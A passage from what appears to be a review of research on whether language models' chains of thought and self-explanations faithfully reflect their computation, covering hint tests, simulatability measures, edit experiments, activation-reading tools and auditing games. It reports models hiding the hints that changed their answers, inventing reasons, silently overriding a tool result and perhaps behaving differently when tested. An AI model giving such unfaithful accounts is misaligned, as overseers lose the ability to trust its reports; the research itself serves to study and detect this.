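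Researchers often assume that a written chain of thought describes the computation that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 chain-of-thought papers from 2024 and 2025. About 22 per cent based a method or a safety argument on this assumption, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

### The hint test

Suppose a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and it answers C. She asks again in a new conversation, but adds "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model now answers B, the hint probably changed its answer, and she checks whether the chain of thought mentions the professor. She repeats this with many questions, keeps only those where the model switched to the hinted option, and calculates:

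mention rate = switched answers whose chain mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers

If 40 answers change after a hint is added and 10 of their chains of thought mention the hint, the mention rate is 25 per cent. A few of the 40 might have changed without the hint, since models don't always give the same answer twice. This is a bigger problem when the hint is correct, because the model may get the question right on its second attempt.

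In 2023 Turpin and colleagues rearranged the options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct answer always had the same letter, a pattern the prompt never stated. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the next question too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and contained detailed arguments for whichever answer the models gave. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study did not mention the position of the stockings they chose either.

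By 2025 developers were training reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before replying. Chen and colleagues gave hints to two of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

### Newer figures

The rate at which models mention hints in their chains of thought depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59 per cent of the time, while *Lie to Me* (2026) reported 74.8 per cent. The studies used different questions, hints and criteria for what counted as a mention. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) describes a comparison in which a keyword search gave a rate of 74.4 per cent and a language model acting as judge gave 69.7 per cent for the same chains. The choice of method also changed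 which models ranked as more faithful. We therefore can't treat any one of these figures as the rate at which DeepSeek-R1 admits to using hints.

*Lie to Me* also compared the chain of thought with the answer that follows it, which often includes a short explanation. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its chains but in none of its answers. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it in 99 per cent of its chains and 80 per cent of its answers. These figures are rough because they come from a keyword search. Still, a user who sees only the answer may learn much less about what influenced it.

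A chain of thought can also mention information without stating that it affected the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard. They gave 15 open models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with information about the user's political or ethical views. When the answer took the user's side, they checked whether the chain stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

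Every model stated this decision more often when the prompt summarised the user's views than when the model had to infer them from, say, emails or browsing history. Every model also stated it more often when the information was in the user's message than when it came from a tool, such as an email search, even though the wording was identical. This second difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B.

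Some of these answers may have matched the user's views by coincidence, in which case there was no influence to report in the chain of thought. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by using only cases where the model took no firm position when it lacked the information. Even so, the differences between conditions are more informative than the rates.

### Contradictions without a hint

In everyday use, people rarely give a model a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked instead for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro. The model wrote that the river is in India, in the northern hemisphere, and that Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina, in the southern hemisphere. It correctly answered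 no.

In a separate conversation, they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. By the same reasoning the answer is yes, but the model wrote that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents, and again answered no. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times for the river and 126 times for the salt flat. It seems to have been biased towards no and to have produced a reason each time.

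Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs of questions, on topics such as film release dates, and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or no on similar questions, and its mistakes had to be in that direction.

By this measure, 13 per cent of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o mini, 7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, the figure was 0.04 per cent, or only two pairs. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' much worse result for the same model, because they counted only answers that a hint had changed. Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, including the many where nothing was biasing the model towards a wrong answer.

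Some of the contradictions may have a more innocent explanation. The wording of a question might affect which facts the model recalls, and the chain might then be an accurate account of how the model used them. But probes could partly detect the lean towards yes or no in the model's activations before it began to reason. Arcuschin and colleagues think this favours their interpretation, though they say they have not established what causes what.

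Longer reasoning did not always reduce unfaithfulness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced slightly more unfaithful pairs when it could write up to 64,000 tokens instead of 1,024. With the higher limit, it made up reasons for saying yes or no to some questions it had declined to answer at the lower limit for lack of information.

### Four requirements and a triangle

A chain can go wrong in several ways at once, which Barez and colleagues' four requirements help to separate. Suppose a model solving the earlier triangle problem, with legs of 5 and 12 cm, writes:

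third side = √(25 + 144) = 16

perimeter = 5 + 12 + 13 = 30

The answer is right, but the model wrote that the third side was 16 and then used 13 in the sum. Barez and colleagues adapt this example from real chains of thought in which Arcuschin and colleagues found that models corrected errors without noting the correction.

| Requirement | What it demands | How this chain does |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step makes a difference to the answer | It fails, because using the 16 would have given 33 |
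| Causal dependence | The answer depends on the reasoning in the chain | It may pass, if changing the 13 to 14 makes the model answer 31 |
| Completeness | The chain includes every critical cause | It fails, because it does not explain where the 13 came from |
| Soundness | The reasoning is correct | It fails, because the square root of 169 is 13 |

A careful reader would notice that something is wrong here. But if the model had remembered that this triangle has a perimeter of 30 and written 13 in both places, the chain would look correct, and only an experiment could show that the model hadn't used it.

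### Is it unfaithful to leave out a hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, accept that models often leave hints out of their chains of thought but deny that this makes the chains unfaithful. Any description in words must omit most of a model's computation, so a chain that leaves out a hint may be incomplete but still accurate about the reasoning it does describe.

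Researchers ran the hint test on three small models, and at least 80 per cent of the chains failed to mention the hint that had changed the answer. To find out whether these chains affected the answers, they replaced each one with three dots. In many of their tests, more than 20 per cent of the answers changed, and in one test 60 per cent did. At least some of the chains were therefore affecting the answer.

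They also measured how much of a hint's influence passed through the chain. Suppose the hint favours answer B. The researchers collect one chain that the model wrote without the hint and another that it wrote with the hint but that doesn't mention it. They then combine the chains with different prompts and record the probability of B:

direct effect = P(B with hint, chain written without it) − P(B without hint, chain written without it)

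indirect effect = P(B without hint, chain written with it) − P(B without hint, chain written without it)

Suppose a model gives B, the hinted answer, a probability of 10 per cent when it has neither the hint nor the chain of thought that the hint influenced. If the probability is 40 per cent with only the hint and 35 per cent with only that chain, the direct effect is 30 percentage points and the indirect effect is 25. Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for the hint about a professor in all three models on all three sets of questions. The hint changed what the models wrote, and that text made the hinted answer more likely.

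This is good evidence that a silent chain can be part of the process that produces the answer, but the chain may still describe that process poorly. A model might write a one-sided case for B because the professor favours B, and then answer B because of that case. A reader would see arguments that did affect the answer, but not why the model made them. Something similar may have happened when Haiku worked backwards from the user's answer to get a cosine of 0.8.

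Zaman and Srivastava also argue that models would mention more hints if they had more chances. When Gemma 3 4B wrote 16 chains for the same question, at least one mentioned the professor about 90 per cent of the time. But a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the professor in each chain would be enough to produce that result, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. At that rate, someone who read a single chain would usually be misled. For hints hidden in a question's metadata or in a pattern of black squares, extra attempts made little difference in the small models.

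The judge they used was also poor and found only 31 per cent of the mentions that people found, so they repeated the main comparisons using only chains that contained none of the hint's words. They reached the same conclusions.

Barez and colleagues concede that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount of it dangerous. Both sides accept that the chain leaves out a cause of the answer. Barez and colleagues count this as unfaithful because they consider completeness part of faithfulness.

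### Does the answer follow the text?

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues tested whether models need their chains of thought by cutting each chain off after each sentence and asking for the answer. If a model gives the same answer after the first sentence as after the full chain, it probably did not need the rest. By this measure, chains became less faithful in models with more than 13 billion parameters.

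*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questioned whether this result, which came from a single family of models, would hold for others. A simpler reading is that a larger model can answer more questions without any reasoning, so cutting off its chain of thought makes less difference. The test may partly measure how easy the questions are for the model.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) tested the effect of difficulty more directly. Jia and Mu took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the model relies on the text, the error should carry through to the answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the error carried through in 3.9 per cent of cases on school maths problems (where the model's accuracy was 86.5 per cent), 22.3 per cent on knowledge questions (accuracy 74.8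 per cent) and 40.9 per cent on hard reasoning problems (accuracy 57.9 per cent). Errors therefore had more effect on the types of question where the model was less accurate.

Jia and Mu had changed numbers in the maths problems but inserted false statements elsewhere, so they also tried the other combinations. False statements in school maths carried through in 6.5 per cent of cases, compared with 64.5 per cent for wrong numbers in hard arithmetic problems. Jia and Mu attribute almost all of the variation to difficulty. But their earlier tests had included false statements in the same kind of hard arithmetic problem, and at most 24 per cent of those carried through, so the kind of error also seems to matter when a problem is hard.

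A model that recovers from an error may still have used the text. If it writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7", it must have read the wrong step. Jia and Mu had a language model judge which recoveries were of this kind. Depending on the judge's instructions, the share of recoveries in which Gemma had silently ignored the error ranged from 4 to 89 per cent. A version of Llama or Qwen trained to check its reasoning might also resist errors while depending on its chain of thought. In Jia and Mu's tests, a DeepSeek model with such training carried fewer errors through to its answer than Gemma did.

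They used only chains that had led to correct answers, and this kind of selection can bias the result. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right. When researchers edit a step, the final answer changes as it should in 60 of those 80 cases, but in only 8 of the other 20. The rate is 68 per cent for all the problems and 75 per cent for the correct ones alone. Pan and Pan show that the gap always equals:

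gap = covariance of (answer follows the edit) and (original answer correct) ÷ share of original answers correct

In the example, this is 0.056 ÷ 0.8 = 0.07, or 7 percentage points. Pan and Pan found a gap of 7.4 points for GLM-5.3 on arithmetic problems. Nobody knows how large the gap would be for Jia and Mu's tests, where they had to leave out a larger share of problems from the hardest set than from any other.

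METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that difficulty played a similar role when it studied how models use clues. It gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. Some clues needed no working, such as that the answer is 8, while others did, such as that the answer is the number of primes below 20. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the chain almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it.

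The hints in Chen and colleagues' study mostly gave the answer away, so models could use them without writing about them. This may explain why the study's results look so much worse than METR's. METR's standard was also easier to meet, since a chain of thought can show that a model used a clue without accurately describing everything else that led to the answer.

### Writing out an addition

Haiku said it had carried the 1, but the researchers who traced its computation found no such step. A model that writes down the carry before answering might actually use it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested this on sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers.

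Dalton compared three versions of the 7-billion-weight model Olmo 3 from successive stages of its training. The first was trained to imitate example replies, the second was also trained on pairs of better and worse replies, and the final version was then rewarded for correct answers to problems with checkable answers. Only the final version did significantly better when it wrote out its reasoning, gaining 6.2 percentage points. However, the difference between its gain and the first version's could be due to chance.

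Dalton then gave each version chains that the others had written and asked for a final answer. All three did about equally well when they read the same chain, and all did best with chains from the final version. The training therefore seems to have improved how the model writes out its working more than how it reads it. But the experiment can't show whether the models calculated from the written steps or copied an answer that was already there.

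To see which steps mattered, Dalton blocked the model's access to one step at a time as it continued a chain. Blocking the line that used a carry, such as "the hundreds place is 2 + 4 + 1", had little more effect than blocking a random line. The model could still read the line before it, which gave the tens total as 12 and the carry as 1. Blocking both lines made the final version get the relevant digit wrong significantly more often than blocking a random pair of lines did.

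A test that removes one step at a time could therefore wrongly suggest that the model doesn't need its written carries. But blocking both lines also disturbed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so losing the carry may not explain the whole effect.

Dalton also looked for carries in the activations. Probes could read them about equally well in the earliest and final versions, but attempts to change them rarely worked. The most successful method produced the complete answer that matched the new carry in 12.5 per cent of cases in the final version and 1.6 per cent in the earliest. The carry may be spread across the activations in a way that these methods miss, or the model may not use the information that the probes detect. The written carry was easier to connect to the answer than any internal one.

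These results come from one small model, and Dalton excluded chains that never reached an answer. The middle version was also sensitive to the steps about carrying, but its accuracy did not improve in the same way, so a model can depend on its written working and still use it poorly.

### When the text is evidence of the process

Researchers can first check whether the model can answer without writing anything. If it gets 17 × 45 right only when it writes out the steps, it probably relies partly on the text. They can then change "7 × 45 = 315" to "7 × 45 = 325" and let the model continue. If it answers 775 instead of 765, it used that line. If it still answers 765, it may have either not used the line or corrected it, and researchers would have to read the rest of the text to find out which.

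Without such experiments, it is hard to tell a faithful chain from an unfaithful one by reading it. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, compared ways of telling them apart on five collections of chains already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. On chains written by a Qwen3 model, a language model that saw only the text averaged 57.5 per cent, against 50 for guessing. A classifier that read the Qwen3 model's activations through the Jacobian lens averaged 75 per cent.

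Even a chain that contributes to the answer can leave out other things that influenced it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared the features active in five models when they answered directly with those active when they answered after a chain of thought. Removing the features common to both made the answer much less likely, while removing the same number of other features had almost no effect. The researchers also looked at what some of the common features represented, and found that the chain did not always mention it.

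It is therefore safer to draw conclusions from what a chain includes than from what it leaves out. If a model writes that it will choose B because a professor recommends it, the professor's opinion may well have influenced the choice, and we can test this by deleting the opinion from the prompt. If the chain never mentions the professor, we can't conclude that the opinion had no effect, especially when the model could have followed it without writing out any steps.

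## How well do self-explanations predict behaviour, and do interpretability tools do better?

Suppose a language model predicts heart disease from a patient's record and gives the patient's age as the deciding factor. If that explanation is right, the model should be less likely to predict heart disease for a younger patient with an otherwise identical record. Researchers can test this by giving the model the second record, without looking inside the model. The simulatability of an explanation is how much it helps an observer predict the model's outputs on other inputs like this one.

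*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes an early study, from 2023, in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but how convincing they found them did not correlate with how well the explanations helped them predict the models' behaviour. The paper also warns that observers may rely on what they know about the world. For example, most people would guess that a model won't diagnose heart disease in a healthy 20-year-old, whatever explanation they had read.

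### Measuring the gain

To separate the explanation's contribution from the observer's own knowledge, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* had observers make each prediction twice, first without the explanation and then with it. The resulting measure is the Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose an observer correctly predicts 70 answers out of 100 without explanations and 79 with them. The NSG is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.3, so the explanations removed 30 per cent of the errors. An NSG of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative one means they made the predictions worse. The gain is divided by the original error rate because an observer who starts with few errors has little room to improve. For an observer who was already right 90 per cent of the time, the same 9-point gain would give an NSG of 0.9.

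The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most pairs came from real data on patients, employees, bank customers and people's incomes, and the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Five language models acted as the observers.

The cases in a pair had to be similar, because otherwise the result would depend on beliefs that the model's explanation didn't cover. For example, a model might explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. To predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, an observer would also have to know how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs.

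On average, every model's explanations helped observers predict its behaviour. The NSG ranged from 11 per cent for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5 per cent for Gemma 3 4B, and was above 25 per cent for 14 of the 18 models. The two strongest observers gained about 5 percentage points in accuracy from the explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

For the Qwen 3 models, the researchers also compared the explanations with the chains of thought. The explanations were more useful, although the chains were more than five times as long. The observers may have had trouble finding the important parts of the chains.

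### Would another model's explanation do as well?

Without an explanation, the observers expected the models' answers to change too often. When a model gave the same answer to both cases, they predicted a different one 17 to 39 per cent of the time. Explanations reduced this to between 12 and 20 per cent. But any sensible argument for the first answer might have made them less likely to expect a change, even if the model had never used that argument.

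The researchers tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised how recently she had joined, while Sonnet 4.5 mentioned her low salary, junior position, age and education. In the second record, she had more education and had been at the company longer, and the two models disagreed. All five observers predicted the model's answer correctly when they had its own explanation and wrongly when they had the other model's.

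The average difference was much smaller. For the GPT-5 models, the NSG was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with other models' explanations. For Gemma 3, the figures were 35.0 and 33.2 per cent. In all five model families, observers got roughly nine tenths of the benefit from another model's explanation when that model had reached the same answer. This resembles Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, in which people who had never seen the job applicant's file gave much the same reasons as those who had.

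The remaining tenth is good evidence that a model's explanations contain some information specific to that model, but it doesn't show how the model got that information. In a summary of the study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that models may be able to introspect, or may have learned facts about their own behaviour during training.

### Explanations that mislead everyone

Some explanations were misleading. For 5 to 15 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

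The researchers call these explanations "highly misleading", but the figure may overstate how often the explanations caused the observers' errors. It counts every pair on which all five observers were wrong when given the explanation, including any on which they would have been wrong without it. Models also sometimes give different answers to the same question, and no explanation could let observers predict this variation. This randomness alone limited the NSG for Qwen3-32B to about 78 per cent, still far above the 36 per cent the model achieved.

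Moral dilemmas produced the worst explanations, with an average NSG of 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for predicting diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's explanations of its moral choices had an NSG of −30 per cent. In the results for income, explanations were more likely to mislead when the two people differed in education or occupation, while a difference in race or sex had almost no effect. These results don't support the suspicion that the models were hiding prejudice. The explanations seem to have been less accurate about how the models used the relevant facts.

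### Where exactly would the answer change?

Suppose a model predicts that a man with a blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease, and that it would change its prediction if his blood pressure were 110 or lower. If a doctor asks what blood pressure would have changed the prediction, 110 is the most informative answer. An answer of 80 is correct but not very helpful, and 125 is wrong.

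Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models questions like this. To find the correct answers, they built small datasets containing every combination of a few features. One dataset paired 80 ages with 24 levels of education. For each of the 1,920 combinations, every model predicted whether the person earned over $50,000.

When asked for any change that would reverse the prediction, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 was asked how a house would need to differ for o3 to value it at over $1.5 million. In 46 per cent of cases, it described the largest house in the dataset, with four floors and 10,000 square feet.

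When asked for the smallest change that would reverse their prediction, the models made changes that were too small. On the income dataset, the share of changes that reversed the prediction fell from 97 to 36 per cent. No model found the smallest change more than 32 per cent of the time on any of the three datasets.

o3 made no mistakes in a separate test of which records were most alike, so arithmetic was not the main problem. Mayne and colleagues read 30 chains of thought by a version of DeepSeek-R1 and found that it never tried to predict its own answer and often wrote as if some other model had made the prediction. When they told it to predict its own answer, the share of changes that worked rose only from 21 to 23 per cent. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar likewise found, in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), that models' predictions often disagreed with the models'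 own accounts of what would change those predictions.

These results are compatible with the positive ones. An observer can make many correct predictions by knowing that blood pressure mattered and in which direction, but finding the smallest change that switches the answer requires knowing exactly where the switch happens. Similarly, a driver may truthfully say that she stops at yellow lights if she is far enough away, without knowing how many metres that is.

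### Explaining a mistake nobody planned

A question about income or heart disease lists the features the model could have used, but in everyday use, almost anything in a long prompt might have influenced the answer. *Would this change your answer?* introduced CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated method for finding what in such prompts causes a model's odd behaviour.

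The target model answers each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour. It then works as an agent, making 10 to 15 edits to the prompt and running the target model 30 times on each version. Finally, it judges how well the experiments support its explanation. Each investigation costs one or two dollars.

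One prompt asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some code that contained this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random number × max) + min

The random number is at least 0 and less than 1, and "floor" means rounding down. So randomNum(10, 2) picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, giving a result from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses.

When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", without changing what the code did, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Gemma was wrong about 57 per cent of the time with the names "upper" and "lower", but only about 10 per cent of the time with "multiplier" and "offset". Renaming only one of "max" and "min" also removed most of the errors. Gemma evidently tended to treat a function with a "max" and a "min" as one that returns values between them. Adding a comment that explained what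 the parameters did reduced the error rate only to 73 per cent.

Models' own explanations did little to help observers predict behaviour like this. The CHIVE researchers asked two Qwen models why they had behaved as they did, then showed the explanations to five observers. The observers predicted the effects of edits no better than when they had only the conversation. One of the models was Qwen3-8B, whose explanations had removed 29 per cent of observers' errors in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. The difference is therefore probably due more to the task than to the model, although the CHIVE researchers had turned off Qwen3-8B's reasoning.

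People, too, accurately reported how they had weighed up homes but overlooked how a stocking's position affected their choice. CHIVE found a position effect in a model. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning turned on, had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, every time, and its chain of thought mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, about as often as we would expect if it chose at random.

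### Three tools for reading activations

An interpretability tool might reveal causes that the model doesn't mention. The researchers tested three that turn activations into words.

An activation oracle is a copy of the target model with extra training in answering questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) inserted activations from the target model at placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, then added a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". They trained their oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions the target model had received or whether a statement was true, and others required the oracle to predict the words just before or after the text that the activations came from.

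A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the target model. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the difference between the two:

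error = average of (original activation − recovered activation)²

According to *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic scores descriptions in this indirect way because nobody knows what an activation really encodes. The descriptions capture 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations, but they often contain false details. When the model read a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that specific details were less reliable than general themes, and less reliable than claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

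A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a small number of active features, similar to those in Haiku's attribution graphs. Another model writes a short label for each feature based on when the feature is active.

### Did the tools improve the predictions?

The CHIVE researchers turned their experiments into claims, for example that renaming "max" and "min" would change how often Gemma got the range wrong. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. An observer then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. When given one of the tools, the observer could also make up to five queries about the target model's activations.

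The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. The score is the chance that an observer gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions would score 1.

| What the observer could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
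| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Conversation and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the observers, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B either. Allowing more queries made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

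The observers did sometimes use the tools. Gemma once recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't write text. The natural-language autoencoder's output showed no sign that Gemma was taking this into account, and Opus correctly predicted that stressing the need for written replies would not change the recommendation.

In another case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals, but the user hadn't said which streamer. It filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about naming famous streamers, such as xqc, and Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. Across all the claims, helpful and harmful outputs roughly cancelled out.

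### Concepts without causes

The outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the resulting behaviour, but almost never connected them. Across 479 claims about edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the cause in only three (0.6 per cent). Reading the description of every token raised this only to 1.2 per cent, so the low rate was not simply due to observers picking the wrong tokens to examine.

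Weaker clues were more common. The descriptions contained some support for the proposed cause in 47 per cent of the cases where the edit mattered, but also in 30 per cent of the cases where it did not. Most of these clues seem to have repeated what an observer could already see in the conversation, since adding them to predictions made from the conversation barely improved the score.

When observers found no connection, they tended to conclude that the edit would not matter. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent on claims about edits that had no effect, but fell from 73 to 63 per cent on claims about those that had one.

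The activations may not contain the relationship between cause and behaviour. A model's activations at "max" and "min" might represent the names, while the weights determine what the model does with them. Gurnee and colleagues' lens had a similar limit. But the activations may contain the relationship, and better tools might find it.

### Why the same tools do well in auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to keep a secret and then test whether an investigator can discover it. In one game, researchers fine-tuned 20 models to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. In a second game, where models followed coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59 per cent and the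 best earlier method scored 52 per cent.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their autoencoder to an AI agent investigating a model that researchers had trained to be misaligned. The agent found the root cause of the misalignment more often than agents with other tools did, sometimes without seeing the data that had caused it.

In the word game, an investigator can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation. If "moon" keeps appearing in the oracle's answers when nobody has mentioned it, it is probably the secret. Injected thoughts also stand out because they don't belong in the conversation. This strategy doesn't help with randomNum, where the cause is already in the prompt and the difficulty is distinguishing it from everything else there.

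An activation oracle can also succeed in an auditing game by recovering text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the words around an activation and answer from those, as any reader of the text could. Karvonen and colleagues guarded against this by choosing secrets that the text did not reveal. Even so, a method with no access to activations was competitive with their oracle. This method starts the user's next message with words like "The secret is" and lets the model finish it. The oracle did at least as well on two of the three kinds of secret, but worse on the third.

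### What the prediction test leaves out

The CHIVE researchers let observers read activations but not change them. Changing the activations and rerunning the model would have meant nearly running the experiment whose result the observers had to predict. The restriction was necessary for a fair test, but it excluded methods such as activation patching, which are the best at identifying causes inside a model. The test therefore shows that three ways of reading activations did not help, but it does not rule out that other interpretability methods could explain natural behaviour.

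Researchers can learn more from the same tools by intervening on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Their autoencoder produced a description of the model's activations, which suggested that the model already planned to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and edited the rest to match, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, this changed the rhyme, usually to "mouse" or "house". The description must therefore have captured something that influenced what the model wrote next.

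An explanation can also help observers predict a model's answers without correctly describing how the model computes them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 would let someone predict its answer to 36 + 59, or to any other sum it gets right, because carrying always gives the correct answer. Changing the numbers in the question would never reveal that the claim is false, which Lindsey and colleagues discovered by looking inside the model. A high NSG is therefore evidence that an explanation identifies what the model's answers depend on, but not that it describes how the model computes them.

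Anyone who can rerun the model should test its behaviour directly rather than rely on predictions. If a company wants to know whether a model rejected an applicant because of her age, it can change the age and run the model again. The model's explanation is still useful as a quick list of what to change first, especially when the model had to weigh a few stated facts. But the company should also change facts that the explanation leaves out.

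Reading activations may be similarly useful for suggesting causes to test, though perhaps less than it first appears. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated a case in which Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve a calculation whose answer is 491. They had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer while reading the question, and an attribution graph supported this. Confirming this cause was harder than guessing it. When the CHIVE researchers described the behaviour to two older Claude models, both guessed this cause first in all ten attempts.

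Editing the prompt can't definitively answer some questions, such as whether a model behaves well in a safety test only because it suspects a test, even if it never says so. Developers can make the scenario more realistic, but they can't directly observe what the model believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their autoencoder's descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often after they made the evaluations more realistic. This is reasonable evidence that the descriptions track such suspicions on average, but much weaker evidence about any single conversation, where the description might mention a suspicion the model didn't have.

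## Can training make self-explanations more faithful?

Developers often train models by having people or other models rate their replies. If raters judge explanations by how reasonable they sound, the model learns to write reasonable-sounding explanations. A model that admitted to copying a hint might score worse than one that made up a good argument for the same answer.

Researchers therefore need a standard of correctness that does not depend on how an explanation sounds. They can get one from counterfactual tests, such as deleting a hint, or from internal measurements, such as activation patching. Both can produce thousands of correct answers automatically, and researchers can then fine-tune a model to give those answers when asked about itself.

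Without such training, small models can do very badly. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether its answers to multiple-choice questions would change if they removed a hint. The answer changed for about two thirds of the questions, but the model predicted a change only 8.6 per cent of the time.

If a model improves at explaining itself with training, it may have learned to use information about itself that outsiders lack. Or it may have learned from the examples how it usually behaves, and another model could learn that too. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities by training a second model on the same examples.

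### Predicting the second letter

In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues used this kind of comparison to study whether models know which questions they can answer, and got mixed but mostly positive results. Binder and colleagues later applied it to simple properties of a model's answers. They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 questions about its own answers. For example, a model that would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should answer "u" when asked for the second character of its response. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The test used new kinds of prompt but asked about the same properties.

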